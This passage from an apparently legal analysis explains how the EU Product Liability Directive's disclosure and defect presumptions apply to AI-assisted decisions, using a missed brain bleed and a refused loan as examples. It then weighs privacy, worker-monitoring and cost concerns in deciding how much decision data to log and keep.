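Unlike these rights, the EU's new Product Liability Directive settles who loses when the records are incomplete, though only for some injuries. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

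The directive deals with missing evidence in several steps:

1. A claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging equipment that the law requires.
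4. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
5. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a hospital's AI misses a bleed on a brain scan, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient suffers an injury that treatment would have prevented. If the patient proves that the AI was defective, the court will probably presume that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer then has to show that the radiologist would have missed the bleed anyway. The best evidence would be an opinion the radiologist recorded before seeing the AI's result, but the hospital would hold that record, if it exists. Uncertainty about the AI's role would therefore count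 against the manufacturer, much as it counts against the employer under *Mt. Healthy* when causation is in doubt.

A manufacturer that lawfully deleted its logs after six months might escape the second step, because it can disclose only what it still has. The third step won't help much with missing AI logs until the Act's logging duties start to apply.

Gruber can't use the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Nor does it make a bank liable for how its staff used somebody else's software. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider other claims against a lender, under contract, data-protection and equality law. The ordinary rules of proof would generally apply to her in those claims, with some exceptions, such as the lighter burden of proof in discrimination cases.

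In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. According to its preamble, the directive did not need to cover cases in which the AI only gave advice that a person took into account, because causation was no harder to establish there than in cases without AI. Burke's refusal suggests otherwise. The decision is easy to trace to Burke, but finding out whether the advice changed it is among the hardest problems in the subject. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so courts won't have even this limited presumption.

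### How much to log

Privacy is a serious reason to limit what logs contain and how long they are kept. A complete record of Gruber's application would copy her income, debts and bank transactions into another database, and the transactions might reveal an illness or a divorce. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

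If a detailed log records when Hahn opened each page and how often he departed from the score, his manager can also use it to rank him. The workers in Almog's experiment rejected good advice when somebody could see how often they took it. European law gives employees some protection. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer can learn when and why staff looked at his data, but not normally which employees did so. The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, so a bank that used one to analyse its officers' logs would take on further duties and would have to tell the officers first.

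Cost is a weaker argument. If a lender stores 50 kilobytes for each of 100,000 applications a year, the total is 5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. It costs more to link old loan software to a new scoring system, secure the data and answer requests for it, and a small lender would find this hardest to afford.

But the organisation that made the decision holds nearly all the evidence about it. A short log limits what a leak can expose about the bank's customers, but it also gives those customers less evidence for challenging the bank. Fuller records can also help careful staff. If Hahn noted before seeing the score that Gruber's debts were too high, he can show that the judgement was his own.

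An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by applying different rules to different parts of the record. The bank could keep the score, any provisional decision and the final decision for every application, without names, which would be enough to compare people on either side of the line. It could keep the full inputs for refusals until the time limit for a claim had passed, and delete those for approved loans once it no longer needed them for another purpose. It could store officers' names separately and open them only for a dispute or an audit. Gruber would then have evidence for a claim, and the bank would hold far less about everyone else.
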